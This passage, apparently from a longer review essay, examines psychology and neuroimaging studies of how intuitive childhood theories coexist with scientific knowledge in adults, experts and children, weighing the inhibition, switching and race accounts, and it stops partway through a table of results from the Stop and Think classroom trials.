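In the experiments on the ten subjects and on living things, the main evidence of conflict is that people take longer to reach an answer they know. The researchers did not compare them with people who had plenty of time, so we can't attribute their errors to hurry. A student who thinks that a coat produces heat might still think so after an hour's reflection.

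The purpose studies do show that hurry changes people's answers, because only some participants had a deadline. This is closer to the claim that an old idea takes over when people can't stop to think. But the studies cover only one old idea, a very general one, so they don't show that a physicist in a hurry will start to believe in impetus.

### Does a deadline reveal a belief or just cause mistakes?

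People make more mistakes of every sort when they rush. To show that a deadline exposes a hidden belief in purposes, researchers must therefore find that it increases acceptance of false purpose statements more than acceptance of other false statements.

Roberts, Handley and Polito, in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, tested this with 273 people online and then with 250 Australian undergraduates. They used the same 3.2-second limit, along with control statements such as "houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark". After they excluded people who failed basic checks, these were the results:

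| | Accepted, unhurried | Accepted, hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose explanations of nature, online group | 38% | 55% |
| False control statements, online group | 5% | 14% |
| Purpose explanations of nature, students | 39% | 60% |
| False control statements, students | 5% | 15% |

Hurry raised acceptance of purpose explanations about twice as much as acceptance of false controls (17 percentage points against about 9 online). But Roberts and colleagues argue that percentage points are the wrong measure. People differed a lot in how many purpose explanations they accepted and very little in how many false controls, so 9 points is an unusually big change for the controls. When Roberts and colleagues divided each difference by the spread of scores, the results were 0.79 for purpose explanations and 1.03 for false controls online, and 0.96 and 1.48 among the students. They conclude from this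 that deadlines make people accept false statements generally. Otherwise, they argue, we would have to say that people secretly believe that they smoke in order to get lung cancer.

The choice of measure matters a great deal here, and neither measure is clearly right. Hurried people might sometimes run out of time and press "true" without thinking. They would have to do this for about 9.5% of the statements to raise acceptance of the false controls from 5% to 14%. That would also raise acceptance of purpose explanations from 38% to about 44%, but the actual figure was 55%, so blind answers of this sort can't explain the whole effect.

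Hurried people might instead apply a looser standard and accept anything that sounds roughly right. This would change many answers about half-plausible statements but few about absurd ones. Unhurried people already accepted 38% of the purpose explanations, so many of them must have sounded fairly plausible, whereas hardly anyone is tempted by "post-it notes are sticky because they are yellow". A looser standard could therefore explain the results without any special tendency to see purposes in nature. To rule this out, researchers need false statements unrelated to purpose that unhurried people accept just as often.

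Roberts and colleagues also found that the exclusions were uneven. In the online study, 62 people in the hurried group failed the checks, compared with 11 in the unhurried group. Those who failed tended to do worse on questions with a tempting wrong answer. (For example, the ages of Mark and Adam add up to 28, and Mark is 20 years older than Adam. How old is Adam? Many people answer 8, but he is 4.) People who did worse on such questions also tended to accept more purpose explanations. Excluding people who failed the checks, mostly from the hurried group, should therefore have made the effect of hurry look smaller, so this problem doesn't count against Kelemen's conclusion.

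The response times are harder for Kelemen to explain. If adults reject a purpose explanation by holding back an automatic "yes", rejecting one should take longer than accepting one. Among people online who were not rushed, rejections took 4.46 seconds on average and acceptances 4.35, not a reliable difference. Among the students, rejections were slightly faster. Roberts and colleagues found the same result when they looked only at statements that divided people about evenly.

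Roberts and colleagues suggest that educated adults may think of the purpose explanation and the scientific one equally quickly. The two would still coexist, but the childhood explanation would no longer be the default that people must overcome.

Some evidence for a default comes from research without deadlines. Shtulman and Harrington describe a study in which people with Alzheimer's disease were more likely than healthy elderly people to accept explanations such as that rain exists so that plants and animals have water, and to prefer them to physical explanations. But these people may have formed the idea anew, as may the patients who judged fire and wind to be alive.

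### How people understand "why"

Sehrang Joo, Sami Yousif and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale, doubt that a preference for purpose explanations reflects bad reasoning. "Why do trees have leaves?" can mean "How did the leaves get there?" or "What are they for?" In *Implicit questions shape information preferences* (2020), they asked 100 American adults what a person asking various "why" questions really wanted to know. Participants chose the purpose 86% of the time for questions about animals, such as why a dinosaur had a long tail, and 95% of the time for manufactured objects. For nonliving natural things, such as pointy rocks, they chose how the thing came about 87% of the time.

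Joo and colleagues asked another 100 people which question they would rather have answered, and the pattern was similar. A person who chooses the purpose explanation of a dinosaur's tail may be answering the question they think someone asked, or choosing the information they find more useful. Joo and colleagues think this could explain children's answers too. A child who sees a microwave for the first time is better off learning what it is for than how it works. In *Understanding “Why”* (2022), Joo, Yousif and Keil again dispute that people's liking for purpose explanations shows that humans are naturally unscientific.

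This is a good objection to experiments in which people choose between answers to a "why" question, but it applies less well to the deadline experiments, where people judged complete statements as true or false. Its prediction about nonliving nature also seems wrong. If adults take a question about rocks or the sun to be about how things came about, they should find "because warmth nurtures life" a poor explanation of the sun's heat. The objection alone doesn't explain why a deadline would make them accept it more often.

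One possible reason is that hurried people read the statements more loosely. Joo, Yousif and Knobe, in *Teleology beyond explanation*, showed that people can think a thing has a purpose without thinking that the purpose explains it. They told 800 adults about objects with a new use, such as metal tubes made as drinking straws that a whole town now uses only as wind chimes. Participants then rated their agreement with statements about the objects from 0 to 7. They agreed more that the objects have their features because of the original purpose (4.92) than because of the new one (3.09). But they agreed slightly more that the objects are *for* the new purpose (4.36) than for the original one (3.88).

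Someone with three seconds to judge "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" might answer "true" after noticing only that trees produce oxygen and animals breathe it. They may not believe that trees produce oxygen for the sake of animals. With more time, they would notice that "so that" also implies a purpose.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. In *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo (2018) propose that people judge purpose explanations by how well a thing's form suits its supposed function, such as a long tail for keeping balance. They found that people accepted more unwarranted explanations when the fit was good, with or without time pressure. But Joo, Yousif and Knobe found that fit made no difference when people judged only what a thing is for. If people in the deadline experiments were merely agreeing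 that oxygen is useful to animals, fit shouldn't have mattered to them. The two sets of experiments used different materials, so this is only a hint that people were judging the statements as explanations.

Liquin and Lombrozo's proposal doesn't require a childhood default, because people of any age can easily notice a good fit. Roberts and colleagues also cite one of their experiments as an exception to the usual finding that deadlines increase acceptance. A clearer test would use statements that rule out the loose reading, such as "trees first came to produce oxygen because animals needed it". If hurried adults accepted more of these, and the increase was larger than for equally plausible false statements about other things, it would be much harder to attribute the result to wording or careless reading.

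## Do expertise, age or teaching remove the conflict?

A childhood theory might fade from disuse even if learning the scientific one doesn't erase it. If so, people who learned the science decades ago, or who use it every day, should have less trouble with statements that contradict intuition. The biology professors were slower to classify plants than animals, which suggests that expertise doesn't remove the trouble completely, but that experiment covered only one concept. Shtulman and Harrington gave the 200 statements in ten subjects to 104 undergraduates (average age about 20) and 48 older adults (average age about 65).

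### Forty more years

The two groups were equally accurate overall. Both were less accurate on incongruent statements, by 18 percentage points among the younger adults and 16 among the older. But the response lag averaged 0.36 seconds for the younger adults and 0.69 seconds for the older.

Older people are slower at most timed tasks, and these older adults were slower on every kind of statement. They took an average of 4.45 seconds on congruent statements, 27% longer than the younger adults' 3.51. If they had been 27% slower at every part of the task, their lag would have been about 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.36 for the younger adults. The table below, calculated from Shtulman and Harrington's average times, gives each lag in seconds and as a percentage of the same group's average time on congruent statements.

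| Subject | Lag, younger adults | Lag, older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 0.18 (5%) | 0.29 (6%) |
| Evolution | 0.36 (9%) | 0.96 (20%) |
| Fractions | 0.84 (23%) | 2.11 (45%) |
| Genetics | 0.36 (10%) | 0.12 (3%) |
| Germs | 0.07 (2%) | 0.23 (6%) |
| Matter | 0.27 (8%) | 0.63 (15%) |
| Mechanics | 0.10 (3%) | 0.35 (7%) |
| Physiology | 0.49 (19%) | 0.84 (24%) |
| Thermodynamics | 0.52 (14%) | 0.74 (15%) |
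| Waves | 0.46 (13%) | 0.67 (15%) |
| All ten subjects | 0.36 (10%) | 0.69 (16%) |
| All except fractions | 0.31 (9%) | 0.54 (12%) |

The lag was a larger share of the older adults' time in every subject except genetics, though in several subjects the difference was tiny. Fractions had a big effect on the average. Someone who last compared 1/13 with 1/30 at school may have to work out the answer, so the two-second lag could come from lack of practice at arithmetic as much as from a childhood theory of number. With or without fractions, simple general slowing explains only about a third of the difference between the age groups.

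Caution may explain some of the rest. The older adults had a slightly smaller accuracy gap, as we would expect if they took extra time over statements that seemed tricky. Age might also slow difficult decisions more than it slows reading and pressing a key, which would make the lag grow by more than 27%.

The conflict may persist because people keep practising their intuitive theories. Shtulman and Harrington point out that people go on talking about sunrises and warm coats, and that the sun still looks as if it crosses the sky. Someone who has known the science for forty more years has also spent those years seeing and saying things that fit the intuitive theory.

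The younger and older adults were different people who went to school in different eras, so we can't tell whether the older adults' lags had grown, shrunk or stayed the same since they were 20. But the conflict was still there some four decades after most of them had left school.

### Ten science professors

Of the 48 older adults, 21 were professors at Occidental College. Shtulman and Harrington compared the science professors with the humanities professors and with everyone else:

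| Group | Number of people | Accuracy gap | Lag (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-professors | 27 | 20% | 0.72 |
| Humanities professors | 11 | 13% | 0.82 |
| Science professors | 10 | 9% | 0.46 |

The science professors had taken about 16 college courses in science and mathematics, compared with about four in each of the other groups. They were more accurate on both kinds of statement, and their accuracy dropped less on incongruent statements.

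The science professors also had the shortest lag, 36% shorter than the non-professors' and 44% shorter than the humanities professors', but the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. If occupation made no difference, differences at least this large would still turn up by chance about one time in five. Shtulman and Harrington conclude that scientists are no more immune to the conflict than other people, but ten scientists are too few to support that conclusion. The data are compatible both with expertise having no effect on the lag and with expertise cutting it by a third or more.

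Most of the statements also lay outside each professor's own field. The ten professors came from departments of biology, chemistry, geology, kinesiology, psychology and physics, and all of them judged statements on subjects ranging from germs to waves. A professor with no lag in two subjects and a lag of 0.58 seconds in the other eight would still average 0.46 seconds. Shtulman and Young (2024) acknowledge this problem in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* and think it also affects the earlier experiments with biologists and physical scientists. A biologist who studies reactions inside cells may not think about whether plants are alive any more often than other people do. A proper test of expertise would compare, say, a hundred physicists and a hundred historians on the same statements about mechanics.

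Shtulman and Harrington also use the scientists' results to argue that people hold theories rather than the loose pieces of knowledge diSessa describes. They say it would be a stretch to call scientists' beliefs about nature fragmented. But diSessa would expect the pieces to survive in experts, who put them to new uses. Shtulman and Harrington also point out that the lag appeared for at least four of the five concepts in every subject area, which suggests to them that the concepts are connected. But five unconnected ideas could each cause a delay too. Their argument would be more convincing if people who were especially slow on one concept in a subject area were also especially slow on the others.

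### Pictures and a seven-minute lesson

Scientists' expertise is hard to match to the task, so Shtulman and Young tried to make scientific ideas easier for ordinary students to access. They reasoned that help could work in two ways. If it brings the scientific idea to mind before the intuitive one arises, students should become both more accurate and faster on incongruent statements. If both ideas still arise and the help only makes it easier to choose between them, students should become more accurate but might not become faster.

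In the first of two experiments, 100 undergraduates judged 480 statements about life and matter. Between statements, some students saw a scientific image for two seconds, some saw an everyday image, and the rest saw only a cross. For statements about weight, the scientific images were diagrams with an arrow representing weight as a downward force, and the everyday images showed things like dumbbells and scales.

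The students who saw scientific images were slightly more accurate than the others but no faster. Shtulman and Young take this as a sign that both ideas came to mind and that the images helped students choose the scientific one. However, the images didn't improve accuracy reliably more on incongruent statements than on congruent ones, where students had no rival idea to resist. The scientific images may instead have made students more careful. Shtulman and Young doubt this, because everyday images should then have made students less careful and less accurate, and they didn't. But an everyday image, such as a picture of a dumbbell, may not make students less careful even if a scientific image makes them more so.

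The second experiment is more informative because each student served as their own comparison. The 138 undergraduates judged statements about life and matter, took a seven-minute tutorial on one of the two topics, and then judged new statements about both. The matter tutorial explained that all matter has weight, takes up space and consists of atoms. It then challenged the childhood idea of matter, using vapours (matter that people often can't see or feel) and lightning (which people can see but the researchers don't count as matter). The life tutorial did the same for the childhood idea of life, using algae and comets.

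In the topic they had just studied, students' accuracy on incongruent statements rose from 81% to 92%. The accuracy gap between congruent and incongruent statements fell from 10 to 4 percentage points, with no such fall in the other topic. The lag also fell, from 138 to 101 milliseconds, but this was due to practice at the task rather than the tutorial. Students sped up on incongruent statements by 166 milliseconds in the topic they had studied and by 178 milliseconds in the one they hadn't. The lag had also begun to shrink during the first round of statements, before anyone had seen a tutorial.

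Shtulman and Young measured the lag on correct answers only. After the tutorial, these included some answers that students would previously have got wrong, which were presumably difficult and took longer. The results were the same when Shtulman and Young counted the wrong answers too, so these slower answers were not hiding a speedup in the averages.

The tutorial lasted only seven minutes, and the students already knew most of the answers, so it was closer to a reminder than to a course. Practice cut the lag by about a quarter in a single session. Months of practice with statements like "bubbles have weight" might reduce it much further, and the experiment gives no reason to think that the lag would stop shrinking at 101 milliseconds.

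### The same lesson for children

Young and Shtulman gave a shorter version of the second experiment to 142 children aged 5 to 12. The tutorial raised their accuracy on incongruent statements by about 9 percentage points in the topic they had studied and did nothing for the other topic. The children were 260 milliseconds slower on incongruent statements than on congruent ones, and the tutorial had no specific effect on their speed, as with the undergraduates. This lag was a little under a tenth of the roughly three seconds they took to answer each statement, compared with about an eighth of the answering time for the undergraduates.

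Before the experiment, the children also answered brain-teasers with a tempting wrong answer, such as "What do cows drink?" (The answer is water, but many people think of milk.) Those who did better on the brain-teasers learned more from the tutorial, even when Young and Shtulman took age into account. They were also faster on all the statements, but their lag was no shorter. A habit of questioning the first answer seems to help children reach the scientific answer, but it doesn't seem to make the intuitive one interfere less.

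Young and Shtulman conclude that the conflict between science and intuition begins in the earliest stages of learning science. But uncertainty alone could explain the children's lag more simply. Before the tutorial, they got about 65% of the incongruent statements right, when guessing would have given 50%. If they either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew 30% of the answers and guessed another 35% correctly, so more than half of their correct answers were lucky guesses. Uncertainty is a less likely explanation for the undergraduates, who knew far more of the answers.

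### When the right answer comes first

In research on reasoning problems, short lessons look more effective. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. The question about Mark and Adam's ages has the same structure. Many psychologists assumed that people who get the bat-and-ball problem right first think of 10 cents and then correct themselves by thinking harder.

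The two-response method tests this assumption by asking for two answers to the same problem. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, allowed eight seconds for the first answer, little more than people need to read the problem and type a number. Participants also had to remember a pattern of four crosses in a grid while they answered, which left them little attention for working anything out. Then they saw the problem again and could think about it for as long as they liked.

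In their second experiment, 47 people read a short explanation of the right answer after each of three practice problems, while 43 others tried the same problems without explanations. Before and after the practice, everyone answered new versions of the problem with different objects and numbers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct, with explanations | 8% | 54% |
| First answers correct, without explanations | 5% | 11% |
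| Final answers correct, with explanations | 15% | 62% |
| Final answers correct, without explanations | 6% | 12% |

When people who had read the explanations gave a correct final answer, their first answer had also been correct 84% of the time. Among the 34 who came back two months later, first answers had been correct 6% of the time before the explanations and 58% straight afterwards, and were correct 40% of the time when they returned.

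Boissin and colleagues tested whether participants had only learned to halve the first number that came to mind. They used a problem in which a bat and two balls cost $2.60, and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls. Halving the tempting answer of 60 cents gives 30 cents, which is the price of both balls, so one ball costs 15 cents. Correct first answers rose by 23 percentage points with explanations and by 6 without. Some people had therefore learned more than to halve, though the gain was only half as large as on the standard problem. The explanations didn't help with other kinds of trick question.

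A few minutes of explanation can change people's first answers here, even though seven minutes of teaching about matter didn't shorten a lag. The two results are compatible because a person can give the right answer first and still be slower than they would have been without a rival idea. Shtulman and Young's students needed only about a second to answer most incongruent statements correctly. By the standards of the two-response method, many of them probably already had good intuitions about clouds and bacteria, yet they still showed a lag of about a tenth of a second. Boissin and colleagues found no clear effect of training on response times, but people in their experiments took about four seconds to read each problem, solve it and type a first answer, so a delay of a tenth of a second would have been easy to miss.

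The explanations may even have started a competition between answers in some people. In the second experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer. Before the explanations, those who gave wrong first answers were about 5 percentage points less confident in them than in their correct answers to easy control problems. Afterwards, those who still gave the tempting answer were about 30 points less confident in it. The change in the first experiment was smaller and could have been due to chance.

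The bat-and-ball problem is also an imperfect model of learning science. The tempting answer comes from an arithmetic shortcut, and nothing in daily life keeps confirming that the ball costs 10 cents. Boissin and colleagues think the explanations worked so quickly because adults already know the algebra and only need to see that it applies. *Adieu Bias* (Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect on first answers in 147 French speakers, who also learned to solve two other classic problems. In one, people tend to let a stereotype outweigh the numbers they are given. In the other, they tend to judge two facts together to be more likely than one of them alone. Stereotypes are beliefs that people bring with them, so these problems are somewhat closer to intuitive theories.

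The method also works with questions of fact. Most people who hear "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Beucler (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, used two-response experiments to challenge the view that people can avoid this mistake only by deliberately correcting a wrong first answer. But the mistake doesn't come from an early intuitive theory, so this is evidence about careless reading and memory more than about conceptual change.

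In *From Knowledge to Intuition*, Schoenmakers and De Neys (2026) apply the method to counterintuitive science statements. They ask whether people's first answers are correct, and whether this depends on how old people are and the age at which they learned the concept. Their abstract for a May 2026 conference gives these aims but no results. If adults can say that clouds have weight while short of time and busy remembering a pattern, then the scientific idea no longer depends on slow, careful thought. To find out whether the childhood idea still interferes, researchers would also have to compare the speed of those first answers with the speed of answers to matched congruent statements.

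## How does the later theory win: by suppressing the earlier one or by outcompeting it?

When a biologist takes longer to call an elm alive than a pig, the delay shows that the elm is harder to classify, but not how the biologist reaches the right answer. Researchers have proposed three accounts of how this happens.

The most popular explanation is inhibition. The intuitive idea comes to mind, and the person has to suppress it before answering from the scientific one. Suppressing it takes time, which produces the response lag, and people make errors when they fail to suppress it. These errors should be fast, because people have skipped the extra step.

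On the switching account, people have two ways of thinking about a subject and must switch from one to the other, as a bilingual person switches languages. The switch takes time, and people who don't make it answer intuitively. The delay should depend on which way of thinking a person used last, so someone who has just used the scientific idea of matter should find the next question about matter easier.

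On the race account, both ideas start to influence the answer at once, and the stronger one usually wins. No separate process suppresses or selects either idea. The account needs the ideas to count against each other, because completely separate ideas wouldn't slow each other down. Suppose the scientific idea adds 4 units of support per second for its answer, the intuitive idea adds 1, and a person responds once one answer leads by 6 units. When the ideas agree, the lead grows by 5 units per second and the answer takes 1.2 seconds. When they disagree, the lead grows by 3 units per second and the answer takes 2 seconds, which is 0.8 seconds longer. Random variation will sometimes put the wrong answer ahead.

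If the person learned the science better, so that it added 6 units a second, the times would be 0.86 and 1.2 seconds. The lag would fall to about a third of a second, and the person would make fewer errors. Shtulman and Young's tutorial raised accuracy without shortening the lag, which is hard to reconcile with this version of the race unless the tutorial also led students to wait for a bigger lead.

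The two accounts can both be true. Vosniadou, Pnevmatikos and Makris (2018) argue in *The role of executive function* that people need executive control (the abilities that direct attention and thought) to decide which knowledge to access and which to suppress.

### Brain activity during counterintuitive answers

Asking people which process they use doesn't help. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Systematic Review of MRI Neuroimaging for Education Research* that experts who show signs of interference can't tell an interviewer about it. Several groups have therefore looked at brain activity, mostly with functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen where brain cells are working harder.

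The psychologist Kevin Dunbar and two colleagues published an early experiment of this kind in 2007. Students watched films of two balls of different sizes falling, either at the same rate, as they would without air, or with the bigger one falling faster. In students who hadn't studied physics, the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that responds to conflict and errors, was more active during the correct films. In physics students it was more active during the incorrect ones. The physics students might have been suppressing an urge to accept the incorrect films, or the films might have surprised them.

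*An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* (Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues, 2021) describes how Steve Masson and colleagues studied the common belief that a single wire from a battery is enough to light a bulb. Masson's team showed circuit diagrams to physics students who had taken at least five college courses and to arts and humanities students who had never taken physics, even in high school. The physics students had more activity in the anterior cingulate and two regions of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, that researchers associate with inhibition. Brault Foisy and colleagues found a similar prefrontal difference when students judged films of falling objects.

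In both experiments, however, the two groups gave opposite answers to almost everything they saw. The physics students were right at least 93% of the time and the humanities students at most 4%, according to figures collected in *Neural and Cognitive Underpinnings of Counterintuitive Science and Maths Reasoning in Adolescence* (Dumontheil, Brookman-Byrne and colleagues, 2022). The comparisons between the groups also didn't subtract activity on congruent trials. These comparisons could therefore reflect any difference in how the two groups judge a circuit or a falling ball, such as how much they know about it or how hard they think.

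Allaire-Duquette and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing how the same 25 scientists, all with doctorates in physics, responded to matched congruent and incongruent statements. They also included biology, in which the physicists had only basic training.

| Subject | Congruent, % correct | Incongruent, % correct | Lag (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 96 | 81 | 0.64 |
| Biology | 90 | 76 | 0.27 |

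The physics statements came from the participants' own field, unlike most of the statements that Shtulman and Harrington gave to science professors. The physicists' lag was more than twice as long in physics as in biology, the opposite of what we would expect if expertise reduced the conflict. But nobody gave the same statements to biologists, and the physics statements may have been harder. Some may also have been ambiguous, since people with doctorates in physics got a surprising number of the incongruent ones wrong, almost a fifth.

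The scans showed more activity for incongruent statements in the anterior cingulate and several prefrontal regions. In one part of the anterior cingulate, the extra activity came mainly from the biology statements, though the lag was longer for the physics statements. Activity there therefore wasn't a simple measure of what slowed the physicists down.

Allaire-Duquette and colleagues had expected less activity for physics in the regions linked to inhibition, for three possible reasons: experts might have a weaker intuitive idea, a stronger scientific one, or a more efficient way of suppressing the intuitive one. The first two reasons fit the race account, and the third fits inhibition. They acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between them.

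Chemists show much the same pattern. *Coexistence of Misconceptions and Scientific Conceptions in Chemistry Professors* (2020) reports that 17 professors answered more slowly and showed more activity in brain regions linked to inhibition when they judged incongruent statements, such as "The strength of an acid depends on its concentration".

EEG, which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, is much better than functional MRI at showing when something happens in the brain. In *Persistence of the “Moving Things Are Alive” Heuristic into Adulthood*, 28 business school students saw pairs of drawings and had up to two seconds to choose the living thing. The intuitive pairs showed an animal beside a household object, such as a fox and a bowl. The counterintuitive pairs showed a plant beside a vehicle, such as a tree and a helicopter.

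When students chose correctly, two brain waves were larger for the counterintuitive pairs: the N2, measured from 150 to 200 milliseconds after the drawings appeared, and the late positive potential, measured from 250 to 500 milliseconds. Earlier research had linked both waves to conflict and to tasks that need inhibition.

But the two kinds of pair also look different. The experimenters used only 12 drawings, so every intuitive pair contained an animal and every counterintuitive pair contained a plant. A difference that appears within a fifth of a second could come from seeing a fox instead of a tree. The experimenters could have checked this by showing the same pairs and asking which thing can move. That question doesn't conflict with the childhood idea, so if the waves still differed, the drawings would have to be the cause.

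### Why activity in an "inhibition region" is weak evidence

The argument for inhibition has two steps. First, if two statements differ only in whether a misconception gets in the way, the extra brain activity must come from dealing with the misconception. Second, the same brain regions are active when people resist distractions, so people must be dealing with the misconception by inhibiting it.

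The second step is weaker because these regions are active in many kinds of mental work. Suppose a region is active in 90% of tasks that need inhibition and in 60% of equally hard tasks that don't. If we start with a 50% estimate that a task needs inhibition, seeing the region active should raise it only to 60%.

Such overlap seems to be common. Dumontheil and colleagues cite a review of experiments in which people had to withhold a key press. The reviewers attributed most of the brain activity to attention and working memory (holding information in mind), not to stopping itself. Another team scanned chemistry experts and novices and found more frontal activity in the experts, which the team attributed to working memory and the retrieval of knowledge.

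Some neuroscientists think that the prefrontal cortex mainly keeps a goal active and strengthens whatever serves it. A rival idea can then lose without being directly suppressed. If they are right, prefrontal activity is as consistent with the later theory outcompeting the earlier one as with the later theory suppressing it.

Dumontheil's team tried to close this gap by scanning the same 34 adolescents while they solved science and maths problems and took two tests of inhibition. One test required them to withhold a key press, and the other required them to ignore misleading information about numbers. Counterintuitive problems and the inhibition tests activated some of the same prefrontal and parietal regions (the parietal cortex lies towards the top and back of the brain). But two tasks can activate the same region in different ways, so the researchers also compared the patterns of activity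 within each region. Only the parietal patterns were similar across the two kinds of task, and only modestly.

They also compared correct with incorrect answers to counterintuitive problems. On the inhibition account, people answer correctly when suppression succeeds, so we might expect more prefrontal activity for correct answers. The extra activity was in two parietal regions instead. An earlier experiment by Stavy and Babai found a prefrontal difference in adults who compared the perimeters of shapes, so the evidence is mixed. The adolescents got only 60% of the counterintuitive problems right, so many of them may not have learned the science yet.

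### Alzheimer's disease

If healthy adults suppress childhood ideas, people who lose the ability to suppress them should express those ideas again. The Alzheimer's patients who judged the sun, fire or wind to be alive might be an example, and so might those who accepted purpose-based explanations of rain. But Alzheimer's disease damages knowledge as well as inhibition, so a patient whose inhibition is intact may still call the sun alive because they have forgotten the biology.

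The patients seem more likely to have lost the biological idea of life than to have failed to suppress the childhood one, because they favoured movement over biology even when they defined life. If they had only failed to suppress the childhood idea, they would probably have mentioned both.

The evidence about rain is harder to interpret. Patients preferred the explanation based on purpose even when they could see a physical one beside it, so they didn't have to recall the physical explanation. But they may have forgotten too much about the weather to see why the physical explanation was better.

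Competition without suppression could explain both results, because the disease might weaken the later theory until the earlier one is stronger. Patients with damage to the front of the brain who have poor self-control but still know their biology would help to distinguish the two accounts. If they also called the sun alive, lost knowledge couldn't be the reason.

### Do people with better inhibition do better?

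If people use inhibition to override intuitive ideas, those who are better at inhibition should do better on incongruent statements. Researchers often measure inhibition with the Stroop test, in which you might see the word "blue" in red ink and have to name the colour of the ink.

The results are inconsistent. In another 2018 study, Stella Vosniadou and colleagues found that children in third and fifth grade who did better on a Stroop task also had less trouble with counterintuitive questions. But they counted only the Stroop trials in which the word and the ink colour conflicted, so generally quick or attentive children would have done well on both tests. In 2021, Stricker and colleagues gave people maths statements and a test in which they had to reject words that were related to a picture but didn't match it. Performance on this test was unrelated to the lag, and its relationship with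 errors was small and could have been due to chance.

Brookman-Byrne, Mareschal and colleagues (2018), in *Inhibitory control and counterintuitive science and maths reasoning in adolescence*, tested 90 adolescents. Those who were better at ignoring a conflicting meaning were more accurate on counterintuitive problems, and those who were better at withholding a key press were slower on them. Neither result appeared among the 34 adolescents in the later scanning study, where only vocabulary predicted accuracy specifically on counterintuitive problems. A sample that small could easily have missed a real but modest relationship.

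The inhibition account doesn't clearly predict whether people with good inhibition should be faster or slower. If suppression is all or nothing, people who manage it more often will be more accurate but slower, because suppression takes time. If suppression gradually weakens the intuitive idea, people who are good at it should be faster. Either result can therefore count in favour of the account until someone specifies how suppression works.

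A 2024 reanalysis of data from Shtulman and Valcarcel's 150 students points to a statistical reason for the inconsistency. Students who had a large lag on one concept were barely more likely than other students to have large lags on other concepts. Across the 50 concepts, the average correlation between pairs of concepts was 0.01 for the lag and 0.02 for the accuracy gap, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

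The reliability of the whole test, which is how consistently it ranks students, was about 0.60 for both measures. Even this modest figure owes a lot to the number of concepts. A standard formula for the reliability of *k* concepts with an average correlation of *r* is:

*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

With 50 concepts and a correlation of only 0.02 between any two, this reliability estimate still comes to about 0.5. Low reliability makes relationships with other tests look weaker than they are. If a test of inhibition also had a reliability of 0.60, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.3, and a small study might miss it.

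None of this casts doubt on the average lag. If every student were exactly 0.4 seconds slower on incongruent statements, apart from random variation, the expected correlations would still be zero, because students wouldn't differ in any consistent way. Similarly, many standard tests of inhibition slow people down very reliably but are poor at ranking them.

One interpretation of the reanalysis is that the lag depends mainly on what each student knows about each topic, and much less on a general ability to inhibit. But random variation could also produce such low correlations. Each student judged only two congruent and two incongruent statements per concept. Suppose that a student's time on any one statement varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. The lag for one concept, which is the difference between two averages of two, will then vary randomly by the same amount. If students'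 true lags differ with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, the expected correlation between two concepts is

0.2² / (0.2² + 1.5²) ≈ 0.02

So the correlations would be tiny even if some students had much longer lags than others. The same random variation, averaged over 150 students and 50 concepts, would shift the overall lag by only about 0.02 seconds.

The reanalysis also tested whether students with a large lag on one concept in a subject have large lags on the others, which Shtulman and Harrington's argument for connected theories had left untested. A statistical model that grouped the concepts into physics, biology, mathematics and astronomy fitted no better than one that put them all together, and neither fitted well. This result doesn't support connected theories, but the data contain too much random variation for it to be strong evidence against them.

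Inhibition may also be the wrong ability to measure. *The roles of switching and inhibition in adult counterintuitive scientific thinking* (2026) reports on 167 adults who were tested on both abilities. Their speed and accuracy on science questions were more closely related to switching than to inhibition. The researchers conclude that adults switch between older and newer ideas rather than suppressing one in favour of the other. A University of Cambridge article about the research group, *How we understand complex ideas* (2026), makes the weaker claim that the two abilities work together.

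Switching was also related to performance on intuitive questions, which people can answer correctly without changing theories. People who switch well may simply be good at tests in which the subject keeps changing. A more distinctive prediction of the account is that when people answer several incongruent questions about matter in a row, the lag should be longest on the first.

### Which idea acts first?

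People who favour inhibition often assume that the intuitive idea comes to mind first and must be suppressed before the scientific one can be used. Feeney and Travers, in *Are naïve and scientific theories accessed by reasoning processes sequentially*, tested this by recording how people moved a mouse as they answered 200 questions across ten subject areas. People often start to move before they have finished deciding, so the cursor can drift towards a tempting answer.

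Participants were slower when the intuitive and scientific theories disagreed, as in the other experiments. But their cursor movements showed no sign that intuitive theories influenced them any earlier than scientific ones did. Feeney and Travers conclude that the two kinds of theory become available in parallel. This fits Roberts and colleagues' suggestion that educated adults think of purpose explanations and scientific ones equally quickly.

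The result is evidence against intuition always coming first and science second, and it is what we would expect if the two raced. It doesn't rule out inhibition, because a person may still have to suppress one of two ideas that come to mind together. Travers, Rolison and Feeney, in *The temporal dynamics of base rate neglect*, describe this possibility for problems in which people neglect statistical information. The right and wrong answers may come to mind at once, with people giving the wrong one if it is stronger and they can't inhibit it. The method could also miss a brief head start for intuition, because if people read most of a question before they move the mouse, the scientific idea might catch up before the cursor moves.

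### Teaching children to stop and think

Researchers at Birkbeck, University of London, and the UCL Institute of Education based a classroom programme called Stop and Think on the inhibition account. It gives children science and maths questions with tempting wrong answers and trains them to pause before answering. Primary schools in England used it with pupils aged 7 to 10 for about 12 minutes, three times a week, over ten weeks.

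Two large randomised trials have tested the programme. Roy, Rutt and colleagues (2019) reported the first and Takala, Kuo and colleagues (2025) the second, both under the title *Stop and Think*. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations with 95% confidence intervals, between pupils who used the programme and pupils who had normal lessons.

| Trial | Schools | Science | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
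| Roy and colleagues | 89 | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.22) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.19) |
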